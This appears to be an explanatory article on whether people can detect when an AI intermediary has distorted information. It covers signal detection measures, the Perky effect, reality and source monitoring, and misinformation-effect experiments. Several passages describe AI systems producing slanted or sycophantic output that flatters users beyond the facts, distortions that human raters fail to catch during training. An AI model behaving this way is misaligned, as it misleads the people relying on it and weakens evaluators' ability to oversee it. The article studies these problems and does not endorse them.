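# Can people tell when an AI intermediary has distorted what they perceive?

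## What counts as distortion, and how detection is measured

Much of what people learn now passes through AI systems that summarise meetings, rank search results, translate, rewrite emails and answer questions about documents the user has never opened. How reliably do people notice when such a system has given them a false picture? Researchers in psychology and computer science have each studied parts of this question, often under different names.

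A person who missed a meeting reads an AI summary of it. Five colleagues had discussed launching a product in March, and most liked the date. The head of testing objected that the tests would run into April, and the group agreed to return to the question a week later. The summary reads: "The team decided on a March launch. Daniel will draft the customer announcement." Nobody had asked Daniel to do anything. The summary is short and well written, and nothing in it gives the reader a reason to doubt it.

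Anyone can judge from the summary alone whether it is clear and to the point. Judging whether it is faithful requires the transcript or a memory of the meeting, and this reader has neither. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its automatic grader for meeting assistants, which scores only faithfulness and completeness, the qualities that nobody can assess without the source. A colleague who attended can judge faithfulness better because she can compare the summary with what she remembers. Psychologists call this discrepancy detection, which means noticing, while reading or listening, that new information conflicts with memory. It is only as reliable as the memory, which depends in turn on reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined.

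### Kinds of distortion

An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that selects, summarises, alters or presents information on its way to a person. Examples include the meeting assistant and a chatbot that explains what a political party wants. In *Polistemics*, a test of chatbots on election questions, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) call language models in this role "information mediators" and point out that news media and search engines used to fill it. A search engine returns a list of pages for the user to compare, while a chatbot typically merges its sources into one answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, treats this change as a transfer of judgment about what to trust, from the user to the system. The user also no longer sees the material that would expose an error.

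A *distortion* is a difference between source and output that would lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. A difference alone is not enough, because every summary leaves out most of its source. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this idea testable for news previews. They use language models as stand-ins for readers, and compare what a reader would conclude from the headline and picture with what the same reader would conclude from the whole article. They label a preview misleading if the gap substantially changes what the event seems to be or to imply, even if every statement in the preview is true.

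The March meeting example illustrates most of the kinds of distortion. The missing objection from the head of testing is an *omission*. Daniel's task is an *addition*. Reporting a date that most people liked as a decision is an *alteration*. *Slanted selection* would need a longer summary, such as one that accurately gives three sentences to the sales forecast but only half a sentence to testing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a paper on AI-written news summaries, argues that the usual measures of summary quality largely miss this kind because they measure factual accuracy and fluency but not emphasis. *Unwarranted agreement* arises in conversation, as when the reader types "So March is safe?" and the assistant, which has access to the transcript, answers that March looks like a solid plan.

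Researchers divide these categories differently. Khairy and colleagues have a separate category for words credited to the wrong speaker. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of dialogue, includes "viewpoint distortion", where a summary presents as fact something a speaker merely asserted. If a marketing manager wrongly believes that a competitor will launch in May, a summary with this error would read "a competitor will launch in May" instead of the faithful "marketing expects a competitor in May".

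Some cases will stay disputed under any scheme, because whether a difference would mislead depends on the reader. Someone who already knows the testing schedule, for example, loses little by the omission. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by planting a distortion that nobody would defend, but then people are tested on easier cases than they meet at work.

### Distortion that leans one way

A *systematic distortion* errs in the same direction across many outputs, unlike scattered errors, which partly cancel. It can be invisible in any single output. Suppose an assistant summarises twelve weekly meetings and drops one remark from each for length. Each cut is defensible on its own. But if half of all remarks favour the March launch and half oppose it, the chance that random cuts would all come from the same side is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about one in 2,000. Someone with all twelve transcripts could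 quickly spot such a pattern, while someone who reads one summary a week could correctly judge each to be acceptable and see no sign of it. A developer who grades outputs one at a time can miss it too. Peters and colleagues warn that a high average score can hide a model that represents some parties worse than others.

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. It is a systematic distortion, but its direction depends on the user. Two users with opposite opinions may each get agreement, and neither sees the other's conversation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word only for affirming a user's stance when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, and notes that other writers also count excessive praise and emotional validation where there is no factual error.

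One cause of sycophancy is the way developers train models on human ratings. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will pick, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, agreement earns a higher score whether or not the user is right. In an idealised model by Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Some invented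 numbers show how much this can enlarge a bias already in the ratings. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons, which under the standard formula is a one-point lead in score, and the base model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, the trained model endorses it 54% of the time with β at 1 and 76% with β at 2.

Human ratings probably don't fully explain sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that usually share that name. Base models already defer to a claim in the question, before people have rated any of their answers. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects arises mainly in later training.

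Detection matters during rating as well as for the final reader. A *human evaluator* is a person whose judgments of AI output help to train, test or approve a model, and evaluators have the same perceptual limits and habits as other people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the causes of systematic rater error in the training signal. If evaluators cannot see a distortion, their ratings will not steer training away from it and may reinforce it.

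### Noticing, locating, identifying and resisting

"Detecting" a distortion can mean several things, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion in this area. The reader of the meeting summary might *notice* that something is wrong, perhaps because it seems too tidy. She might *locate* the error in the sentence about the decision. She might *identify the distortion's direction or purpose* by seeing that the errors all favour an early launch and that somebody may have set the assistant up to favour it. Or she might *resist* its influence and make the same plans she would have made after reading an accurate summary.

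None of these guarantees the others. People can notice a distortion without locating it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before the company released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, yet the hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. A reader can also find the summary a bit rosy and still book the advertising. A manager who always telephones the head of testing before spending money will avoid the error without noticing the distortion. Purpose is the hardest to establish from the text, because the same slanted summary could come from an operator's instruction, a bias in training, or the supporters of March having talked for longer.

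Each achievement needs its own measure. The *noticing rate* is the share of people who report that something was slanted or altered. *Localisation accuracy* is how often the people who noticed can correctly say where. It has to be compared with the success rate of guessing, which is 10% if one sentence in ten is altered. To test whether people can identify the direction of a distortion, an experimenter can offer two options, with 50% as the guessing rate. Measuring resistance requires a comparison group. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to read either the distorted version or a faithful one, and the influence is the difference in what the two groups believe or decide. Asking people how much a text swayed them cannot replace this comparison, because nobody can observe what they would have concluded from the version they did not read. *Non-conscious processes in changing health-related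 behaviour*, a conceptual paper on interventions that work outside awareness, adds that people often cannot accurately report even their own behaviour, especially after the fact.

A study that ends by asking participants "did it seem biased?" therefore measures only whether they noticed. Most people in experiments on AI steering fail to notice it, but the reliability of that finding depends on the question they were asked.

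People who answer "no" when asked if they noticed a distortion may still have been partly aware of it. This problem also arises in research on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task fail to report something in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) list reasons why someone who half-saw the gorilla might still deny it: doubt about whether it counted as unusual, reluctance to face a follow-up question, or worry that a "yes" would suggest they had neglected the task. Readers of an AI summary could deny noticing a distortion for similar reasons.

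A "yes" answer is also unreliable, because the question suggests that there was something to find. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, a paper on subliminal words, gives this as a reason for not asking participants whether they had seen anything, since people who expect a stimulus may claim to have seen one. Political content is another source of false reports. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) studies the tendency of partisans to see neutral coverage from an opposing outlet as biased against their side. A reader with this tendency would answer "yes" even if the summary were faithful.

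### Hits, false alarms and d′

The remedy is to show some people faithful output and ask them the same question. Nartker and colleagues call the equivalent in their experiments "absent trials". A correct report of distortion is a *hit*, and a report of distortion where there was none is a *false alarm*. Psychologists use signal detection theory to combine the hit and false-alarm rates and separate what people can perceive from what they are inclined to report.

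The theory treats each summary as giving the reader some amount of evidence that something is off. Faithful summaries give some too, through an odd phrase or an unexpected fact. Across many summaries the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for faithful output and one for distorted output. The reader's *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which she starts to say "distorted". *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

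d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell distorted output from faithful output, however often she reports distortion.

Suppose one reader flags 60% of distorted summaries and 20% of faithful ones. Her d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. A more suspicious reader flags 84% of distorted summaries and 46% of faithful ones, so his d′ is also about 1.1. He flags more summaries because his criterion is lower, but he is no better at telling distorted summaries from faithful ones. A study that reported only noticing rates would have ranked him well ahead of her.

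The criterion can also shift with the content. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to judgments of true and false claims, and treats people's tendency to demand less of claims that suit their views as a separate quantity. If readers treat AI output the same way, they will scrutinize sycophantic answers least, because such answers by definition suit the reader.

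Participants start looking for distortion once a researcher has asked about it, so in many experiments researchers can ask each person only once. One answer isn't enough to calculate an individual hit rate, so Nartker and colleagues pool everyone's single answers into one "super subject". The resulting d′ describes the group, but it doesn't show whether everyone is slightly sensitive or a few people are very sensitive and the rest not at all.

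Even a respectable d′ can produce alarms that are mostly wrong, because their reliability depends on how common distortion is. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain one, and that the first reader works through 1,000 of them:

| | Reader says "distorted" | Reader raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted summaries | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Faithful summaries | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

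Of her 220 alarms, 30 are correct, or about 14%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of distorted and faithful summaries, 75% of the same reader's alarms would be correct at the same d′. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* lists this gap among its limitations, because its participants saw equal numbers of true and false stories, whereas most of what people see in daily life is true.

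If she raised her criterion until she flagged only 2% of faithful summaries, about 31% of her alarms would be correct, but with d′ unchanged she would catch only 17% of the distortions. Pooling several readers' judgments would help far more. If twenty readers like her, each using her original criterion, judged the same summary independently, and the organisation acted only when at least half of them flagged it, about 95% of its interventions would be correct and it would still catch 87% of the distorted summaries. This requires twenty readers per summary who don't tend to make the same errors, whereas a chatbot's answer to a private question normally has one reader.

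## Laboratory studies of telling perception from imagination

Suppose the colleague who attended the March meeting later imagined the argument ending with the head of testing giving way. To check the AI summary a week later, she has to know that she only imagined this scene. That is a reality monitoring judgment about a memory. People also make such judgments about whether something is in front of them now, and psychologists have run experiments on this since 1910.

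### The Perky effect

That year Cheves West Perky, working in Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell University, asked people to look at a point on a screen and picture an object there, such as a tomato, a leaf or a banana. Without telling them, she projected a faint patch of colour onto the screen from behind, in the right size and shape and just bright enough to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, none of her subjects realised that they were looking at something real, except on a couple of occasions when somebody mishandled the projector. Onlookers who were not trying to imagine anything saw the patches clearly. The patches still shaped what the subjects reported. Some were surprised that their imagined banana stood upright when they had been trying to picture a horizontal one, and one who set out to picture a maple leaf ended up with an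 elm leaf.

When the psychologist Sydney Segal tried to repeat the experiment decades later, her subjects noticed the patches. She got Perky's result only after putting people into a relaxed state. Some of them then worked even unrelated pictures into what they were imagining. Several people picturing the New York skyline missed a faint image of a tomato on the screen and reported seeing New York at sunset in their imagination.

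Perky could not tell whether her subjects had seen the patches and mistaken them for imagination, or had failed to see them properly. Segal and Fusella used signal detection theory to find out. A faint stimulus appeared on a random half of the trials, and people said whether it was there. They imagined objects while they looked in some blocks of trials and avoided imagining anything in others. Reeves (2026) reports in *Imagery* that in one experiment d′, which measures sensitivity, was 2.74 without imagery and 1.70 with it, while the criterion, which measures bias towards one answer, hardly changed. For an unbiased observer, this would be a fall from about 91% correct to 80%. Segal concluded that imagining something makes a faint picture harder to see, and psychologists now generally use "Perky effect" for this loss of sensitivity.

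Distraction explains the loss poorly. In experiments by Reeves and his collaborators, the loss lasted four or five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds. It also disappeared when they imagined the picture behind the target instead of on top of it, which should have been just as distracting.

Some philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion from Perky's experiment that seeing and imagining can feel exactly alike. Hopkins objects in *What Perky Did Not Show* that Perky's subjects saw only a crude picture of a banana. Someone who sees a banana in a picture does not take a banana to be there, and neither does someone who imagines one, so the subjects confused two states that were already similar. If Hopkins is right, the experiment is poor evidence that people mistake ordinary sight for imagination.

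### How people infer where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the main theory of reality monitoring for memories in 1981. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, and memories of imagined events more traces of the mental work behind them. Later research still relies on these cues. *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, a brain-imaging study of healthy volunteers, uses them to explain how people normally tell the two kinds of memory apart.

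The colleague from the March meeting may remember the objection in the speaker's tone of voice, along with the slide on the wall at the time. Her memory of the head of testing giving way is vaguer, and it comes with a memory of sitting on the bus and wondering how the disagreement would end. She infers that she heard the objection but imagined the head of testing giving way.

In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay widened this theory into the *source monitoring framework*, which also covers judgments between two outside sources (did Anna say this, or was it in the email?) and between two inner ones (did I say this aloud, or only think it?). Its central claim is that people infer where a memory came from when they remember it, using perceptual detail, context, traces of mental effort and plausibility, because the memory carries no label recording its source. They mostly do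 this quickly and without reflection, but sometimes they reason it out, as when the colleague recalls that nobody could have moved the tests and concludes that the head of testing cannot have agreed.

All of these cues can mislead. Someone with a strong imagination may form a mental picture as detailed as many real memories, and people remember little about imagining a scene that came to mind without effort. Plausibility doesn't help if the imagined event was likely. When people have to decide which outside source a memory came from, they make more mistakes the more alike the sources are.

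A common laboratory test uses familiar word pairs. Participants see some pairs complete, such as "salt and pepper", and others with a gap, such as "thunder and …", and imagine the missing word. Later they see the first word of each pair, mixed with words from new pairs, and say whether they saw the second word, imagined it, or never came across the pair.

Suppose a participant studies 40 pairs of each kind and later recognises 36 of each. She says "seen" for 27 of the 36 words she saw and for 6 of the 36 she only imagined. Her source accuracy is (27 + 30)/72, or 79%, where guessing would give 50%. Her d′ is z(75%) − z(17%), or about 1.6, if "seen" counts as a hit for words she saw and a false alarm for words she imagined. Neither measure includes the eight pairs she forgot, because forgetting a word is different from misremembering its source. She made nine errors of the kind Perky's subjects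 made, taking words she had seen for imagined ones, and six in which she took imagined words for seen ones.

### The reality threshold

Perky's experiment is hard to repeat on the same person because once people learn that a real picture may appear, they start looking for one. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing more than 600 people online and giving each a single critical trial.

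Participants watched flickering visual noise, like the static on an old television, and imagined a patch of stripes tilted left or right. After each trial they rated how vivid their mental image was, from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial of the first experiment, real stripes slowly emerged from the noise until they were barely visible. For some participants the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, and for others they were perpendicular. Participants rated their imagery as usual and were asked only afterwards whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

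Dijkstra and Fleming compared three hypotheses about what happens in such a trial. In each, a perceptual signal X is larger when stripes are present, and an imagery signal V is larger when imagination is vivid. Both vary randomly from trial to trial. The hypotheses differ in how X and V produce P, the strength a person uses to judge "real" or "imagined", and I, the vividness she reports. The constant α sets the weight given to X. In all three, she answers "real" if P exceeds a *reality threshold*.

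| Hypothesis | Rule | Prediction when real and imagined stripes match |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and imagery stay separate | P = X, I = V | "Real" is as common as with mismatched stripes, and vividness makes no difference |
| Imagery cancels matching perception, as Perky's results suggest | P = αX − V, I = V | "Real" is less common, and people who say it report weaker imagery |
| Perception and imagery add up | P = I = V + αX | "Real" is more common, and people who say it report stronger imagery |

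To illustrate the adding rule with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 2.5 and a person's image of left-tilted stripes has a strength of 1.8. If real left-tilted stripes add 1.0, the total is 2.8 and she says "real". If the real stripes tilt right, the imagined pattern stays at 1.8 and the real one at 1.0, both below the threshold. A person whose imagery alone reaches 2.7 would report stripes on a screen that showed only noise.

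The results followed the adding rule. When the stripes matched, 41% of participants judged them real, compared with 25% when they did not match. Within the matching group, people who said "real" had rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.1 on average, compared with 2.2 for those who said "imagined". Some participants may have misunderstood and rated the real stripes instead of their imagery, so a second experiment showed only noise on the last trial. Even then, 40 of the 339 participants (12%) reported stripes, and they again gave higher vividness ratings than the rest (2.8 against 2.3).

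Most people in the first experiment therefore dismissed real stripes as imagination, even when asked directly a few seconds later. The stripes were not too faint for them to see, since they did well in a later task where they knew equally faint stripes were present and only had to say which way the stripes tilted.

Dijkstra and Fleming calculated the 16-point gap after leaving out 36 people who reported stripes with the wrong tilt. Some of these people probably reported the tilt they had been imagining instead of the one they were shown, which is also a confusion of imagination with reality. The model explains the direction of the results better than their size. The published simulations set the threshold equal to average imagery strength, so about half of people should report stripes when there is only noise, far more than the 12% who did.

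A single fixed threshold also does not fully explain individual differences. People whose imagery had been vivid on earlier trials more often reported stripes that were not there, as the model predicts. But they also more often dismissed real stripes that matched what they were imagining, which the model does not predict. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set the threshold well.

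They also think the threshold shifts with circumstances, which could explain why Perky found the opposite. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so her subjects may have needed far stronger evidence to judge an image real. Alternatively, her result may have been a fluke in a small sample.

The disagreement with Segal is harder to settle. She found that imagery lowers sensitivity and leaves the criterion unchanged. In three experiments, reported in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) found that people who imagined a pattern became readier to report seeing it, which is a change of criterion. Reeves points out that in Segal and Fusella's data the criterion moved, if anything, the other way. He proposes that an image resembling the target strengthens the signal, but that every image also adds noise, which grows as the target gets clearer.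 Imagery would then help people detect very faint targets and hinder them with more visible ones. His theory explains changes in sensitivity but, as he acknowledges, not what happens to the criterion.

### Confidence does not give the error away

Mistaking imagination for reality would matter less if people felt unsure whenever they did it. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether they do, using two groups of about a hundred people. This time, participants knew that real stripes would appear on half the trials. They looked for the stripes while imagining matching stripes, perpendicular stripes or nothing, said whether the real stripes were there, and rated their confidence with a slider.

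Imagining matching stripes again made people more willing to say yes and left d′ about the same. Participants did not compensate by trusting their "yes" answers less while imagining the stripes, even though more of those answers would be false alarms. A statistical model of their ratings showed that the amount of evidence they needed to feel sure fell along with the amount they needed to say yes. In the second group, average confidence in "yes" answers rose from 51 to 54 points. In the first group, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, so the conclusion that participants did not compensate depends heavily on the model.

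After the experiment, the same people showed that they understood the effect in general. When asked how imagining matching stripes had affected them, the second group answered 68 on average, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it had made them much more likely to report stripes. But people who believed more strongly in the effect had not reliably shown a larger one, and their belief was unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that the later answers drew more on abstract knowledge than on what people had experienced during the task.

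### What brain recordings add

Recordings from individual neurons have weakened the one good defence of the hypothesis that perception and imagery stay separate. That defence was that brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so the overlap they show between seeing and imagining might hide two separate populations of cells. The Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) describes work with 16 patients who had electrodes in their brains. Researchers recorded nearly 1,000 neurons in a region that represents visual objects while the patients looked at pictures of everyday things and then imagined some of them. Nearly half of the neurons that responded to the pictures became active again during imagining. The rest could still help the brain tell the two apart.

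Dijkstra and her colleagues looked for the threshold itself in a brain-imaging study published in *Neuron* in 2025. The study had 24 participants, who each completed 384 trials, according to a list of datasets compiled by Barnett and colleagues. In the scanner, participants imagined tilted stripes while watching noise and said whether real stripes were there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether people thought the stripes were real, even when they had only imagined them, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. The researchers believe that another region, the anterior insula, compares this "reality signal" with a threshold and produces a yes-or-no judgment. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, similarly describe the finding as signals in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain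 regions monitor. The evidence is correlational, and Dijkstra told the magazine that her group still has to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real.

The brain probably uses more than signal strength to tell perception from imagination. Dijkstra said that a very vivid image of a pink elephant would probably not fool anyone, because people know that pink elephants do not exist. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that no single cue could be enough. Imagined scenes can be rich in sensory detail. A feeling of control does not reliably indicate imagination, since some images come to mind unbidden and people also control their attention when they look at real things. On their view, the brain has to weigh several imperfect cues, much as the source monitoring framework proposes for memory.

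### What carries over to AI output

None of these experiments on stripes, pictures and word pairs used text written by an AI, so their implications for AI intermediaries can only be inferred, and part of the analogy fails. Suppose someone reads the false sentence "The team decided on a March launch" in an AI's summary of a meeting. She really has seen those words, so if her reality monitoring works perfectly, she will correctly conclude that they came from outside her own head. But she cannot tell from sensory detail or the absence of mental effort that the sentence is false, because reading a faithful summary would have felt the same.

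The way people make the inference does carry over. People can use the strength of an experience to judge whether it is real because perception is usually stronger than imagination. Readers plausibly use similar rules of thumb to judge what other people tell them. A fluent, specific account that fits its context has often come from someone who was there or who did the work. Language models make these signs less reliable because they can describe a task nobody gave Daniel as fluently as a real one.

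To see how much this could matter under the threshold model, suppose that readers judge accounts only by fluency and detail, and believe those that score above some threshold. If truthful accounts by people score two standard deviations higher on average than invented ones, d′ is 2, and an unbiased reader who sees equal numbers of each will be right 84% of the time. If an AI's faithful and distorted summaries are equally fluent and detailed, their scores have the same distribution, so d′ is 0 and readers do no better than chance, whatever threshold they use. Real readers also use what they know about the subject, so they should do better than chance, though probably not by much when reading about a meeting they missed.

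The confidence results suggest that a user may know that chatbots make mistakes, just as the participants knew that imagining stripes affected their answers, and still feel no less sure of a particular sentence that is wrong. If so, knowing that AI makes errors would do little to protect people from any one of them.

The parallel may not go this far. The stripes appeared for only a couple of seconds and gave people nothing to reason about. A reader can stop at a sentence, ask whether the head of testing would really have accepted March, and call to find out. This slower, more deliberate kind of source monitoring is easier with text than with a flickering screen. But people need some reason to start checking, and nothing in the March summary gives them one.

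The closest evidence from AI material comes from *When fakes feel real* (2026), a brain-imaging study of younger and older adults' tendency to judge AI-made faces as more real than photographs of actual people. Activity in the anterior insula, the region that may apply the threshold in the experiments with stripes, was lower for AI-made faces and also for faces that participants rated as more real. This overlap is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because deciding whether a face belongs to a real person is a different task from deciding whether one is seeing or imagining, and the anterior insula is active in many other tasks.

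The summary can still cause reality monitoring, in its original sense, to fail for the colleague who was at the meeting. When she reads that the team decided on March, she may picture the moment of decision, with the faces and the room from the actual meeting. A month later, this picture could have the sensory detail and context that normally mark a genuine memory. It may then contribute to the misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event makes people's memory of it worse.

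## Laboratory studies of suggested and altered information

Psychologists have studied the misinformation effect since the 1970s, largely because it matters for eyewitness testimony. In the standard experiment, people see an event, receive an account of it that contains an error, and later take a test on what they saw. The colleague's experience with the meeting summary had the same three steps.

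### Stop signs and yield signs

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students a series of slides in which a red Datsun turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. In one slide, the car was at a stop sign for about half of the students and at a yield sign for the rest. All the students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. For 100 students, this question named the wrong sign. The question was about the other car, and its wording presupposed the sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students picked the slide they had seen from each of several pairs. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose the slide with that sign, compared with 41% of the misled students and the 50% expected from guessing.

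The gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because naming the right sign helps people remember it. A second experiment, with 90 students, included a group whose question mentioned no sign. In that group 19 of 30 chose correctly, compared with 21 of 30 who had read about the right sign and 13 of 30 who had read about the wrong one. The misleading question therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, though groups this small give only a rough estimate.

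In a third experiment, with 648 students, Loftus and her co-authors varied when students read the misleading question. It reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides. After two days, students who had read nothing about the sign did no better than chance. A person who reads an AI summary a week after a meeting may likewise remember little to check it against, at least for minor details.

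Later research has supported the effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, finds an average accuracy loss of about three quarters of a standard deviation. It suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena because the results vary so much between studies.

### Does the original memory survive?

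Loftus and her co-authors concluded that the misleading detail becomes part of the memory of the event. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected that the experiment could not show this. Some students might never have noticed the sign. Without a misleading question, these students would guess and half would be right, but after a misleading question they would choose the sign they had read about because they remembered no other. Other students might remember both signs but choose the one in the questionnaire because they assumed it was correct.

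A made-up example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose 40 of 100 students remember the sign they saw. If the other 60 guess, half of them will be right, for a total of 70. Now suppose all 100 get the misleading question, and 30 of the 60 remember the sign it named and choose that one. The remaining 30 guess, so 55 students will be right, 15 fewer than before, although nobody has lost a memory.

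McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the misleading detail from the test. If people had seen a can of Coke in the slides and then read about a can of 7-Up, the usual test would ask them to choose between Coke and 7-Up. The modified test offered Coke and Sunkist, so nobody could choose the drink from the text, and everyone who had missed the Coke had to guess. If the misleading text had damaged people's memory of the Coke, the misled group should still have done worse than the group that had not been misled, but it did about as well.

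There was already evidence against part of the objection. At the end of the experiment with 90 students, Loftus and her co-authors explained its purpose and asked the students which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12%) named both signs correctly. This suggests that few had knowingly gone along with the questionnaire, though many may never have stored the real sign in memory.

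Later work also found traces of the effect on the modified test. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994), a meta-analysis, concluded that misled people can do slightly worse even when the misleading answer is not an option. In one experiment, misled people were as accurate as others on this test but took longer to answer, as if the false detail were interfering.

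*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, 2026) is the most recent attempt to separate the explanations. It replaced the slides with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto, and the questionnaire with statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again named the correct sign less often. The researchers then offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their answers according to their confidence, which discourages them from reporting a sign they do not believe they saw. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Some of it therefore seems to come from a willingness to go along with the account, and the rest from a real problem with memory. It is still unclear whether the false detail overwrites the original or only blocks access to it.

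The answer affects whether an AI's error can be corrected afterwards. If the summary has overwritten the colleague's memory of the objection, telling her about the mistake cannot bring the memory back. If she still has the memory but relies on the summary, a better question or a warning might be enough.

### Asking where a detail came from

In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested whether asking people for the source of a memory would reduce the influence of misleading text. Participants looked at a picture and then read a description that mentioned things the picture did not contain. Some then said yes or no to whether each item had been in the picture. The others said whether they knew each item from the picture, the text, both or neither. The yes/no group often said that items mentioned only in the text had been in the picture, while the group asked for sources showed no misinformation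 effect.

This fits the source monitoring framework. People can answer a yes/no question from a sense of familiarity, and an item from the text feels familiar too. A question about the source makes them look for more evidence, such as a memory of seeing the object or of reading the word. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern among 128 older people.

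Source questions do not always work so well. Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the text straight after seeing the picture, when they could probably still tell the two apart easily. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) showed 180 students slides of a thief stealing a woman's wallet and gave half of them a misleading account of the theft. When students had to choose between the true and the false version of a detail, the misled group was wrong 44% of the time and the other group 29%. When they then had to say where each detail came from, the misled group wrongly attributed 30% of the false details to the slides and the other group 23%, so the gap was about half as large. About a quarter of the misled students said they had seen a display of shoes that only the text had mentioned. Since everyone took the source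 test second, practice on the first test may have influenced these results.

The colleague should therefore ask herself whether she remembers the team deciding on March or only read that it did. She should ask soon, because a week later she may remember the sentence as clearly as the meeting.

### Noticing the conflict

Tousignant and his co-authors focused mainly on what happens while people read. They proposed that a memory is more likely to change if the person does not immediately notice a discrepancy between it and the text.

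To test it, they changed one detail in the account of the theft. The victim's friend had red hair in the slides and short curly black hair in the text. Students read the text one sentence at a time, believing they were judging a graduate student's writing style. Like most readers of an AI summary, they had no particular reason to doubt it. An experimenter then asked whether they had noticed any differences between the text and the slides, and counted only answers that mentioned the hair.

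Very few students noticed it. Of 120 who read at their own pace, 12% of the slower half and 2% of the faster half mentioned the hair. Slow readers might be more careful in general, so in the next experiment the researchers told 90 students either to read slowly or to read as fast as they could. 11% of the slow group noticed, compared with none of the fast group. Students were counted only if they named the hair, so these figures measure noticing and locating together, and lucky guesses are very unlikely to have inflated them.

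A final experiment, with 180 students, measured resistance. Of the students told to read slowly, 63% later gave the right hair colour, compared with 48% of the fast readers. Tousignant and colleagues attribute the difference to discrepancy detection, but on their own figures this seems to be only part of the explanation. If 11% of the slow readers noticed the conflict, as before, and all of them then answered correctly, noticing would account for only about 6 of the 15 points (11% × 52%), because about 48% of them would have been right anyway. The rest may be chance, or slow readers may have been half aware of a conflict that they would not have mentioned to an experimenter. Slow reading may also help people remember that a detail came from the text.

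The way a writer presents a false detail also affects whether readers catch it. In an earlier study by Loftus, people more often falsely remembered a moustache if a question mentioned it in passing ("the intruder who was tall and had a moustache") than if it asked about the moustache directly. An AI summary that begins "Following the decision to launch in March, Daniel will draft the announcement" likewise mentions its most serious error, the decision to launch in March, only in passing.

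Tousignant and his co-authors expect false details to mislead moderately attentive readers most, because they read closely enough to remember the details but not enough to question them. People who barely read the text would be fairly safe because they do not take in the details, and careful readers would be safer because they check them. Paying more attention would therefore not always help. The experiments did not test this, but it is plausible, and many people probably read work documents with moderate attention.

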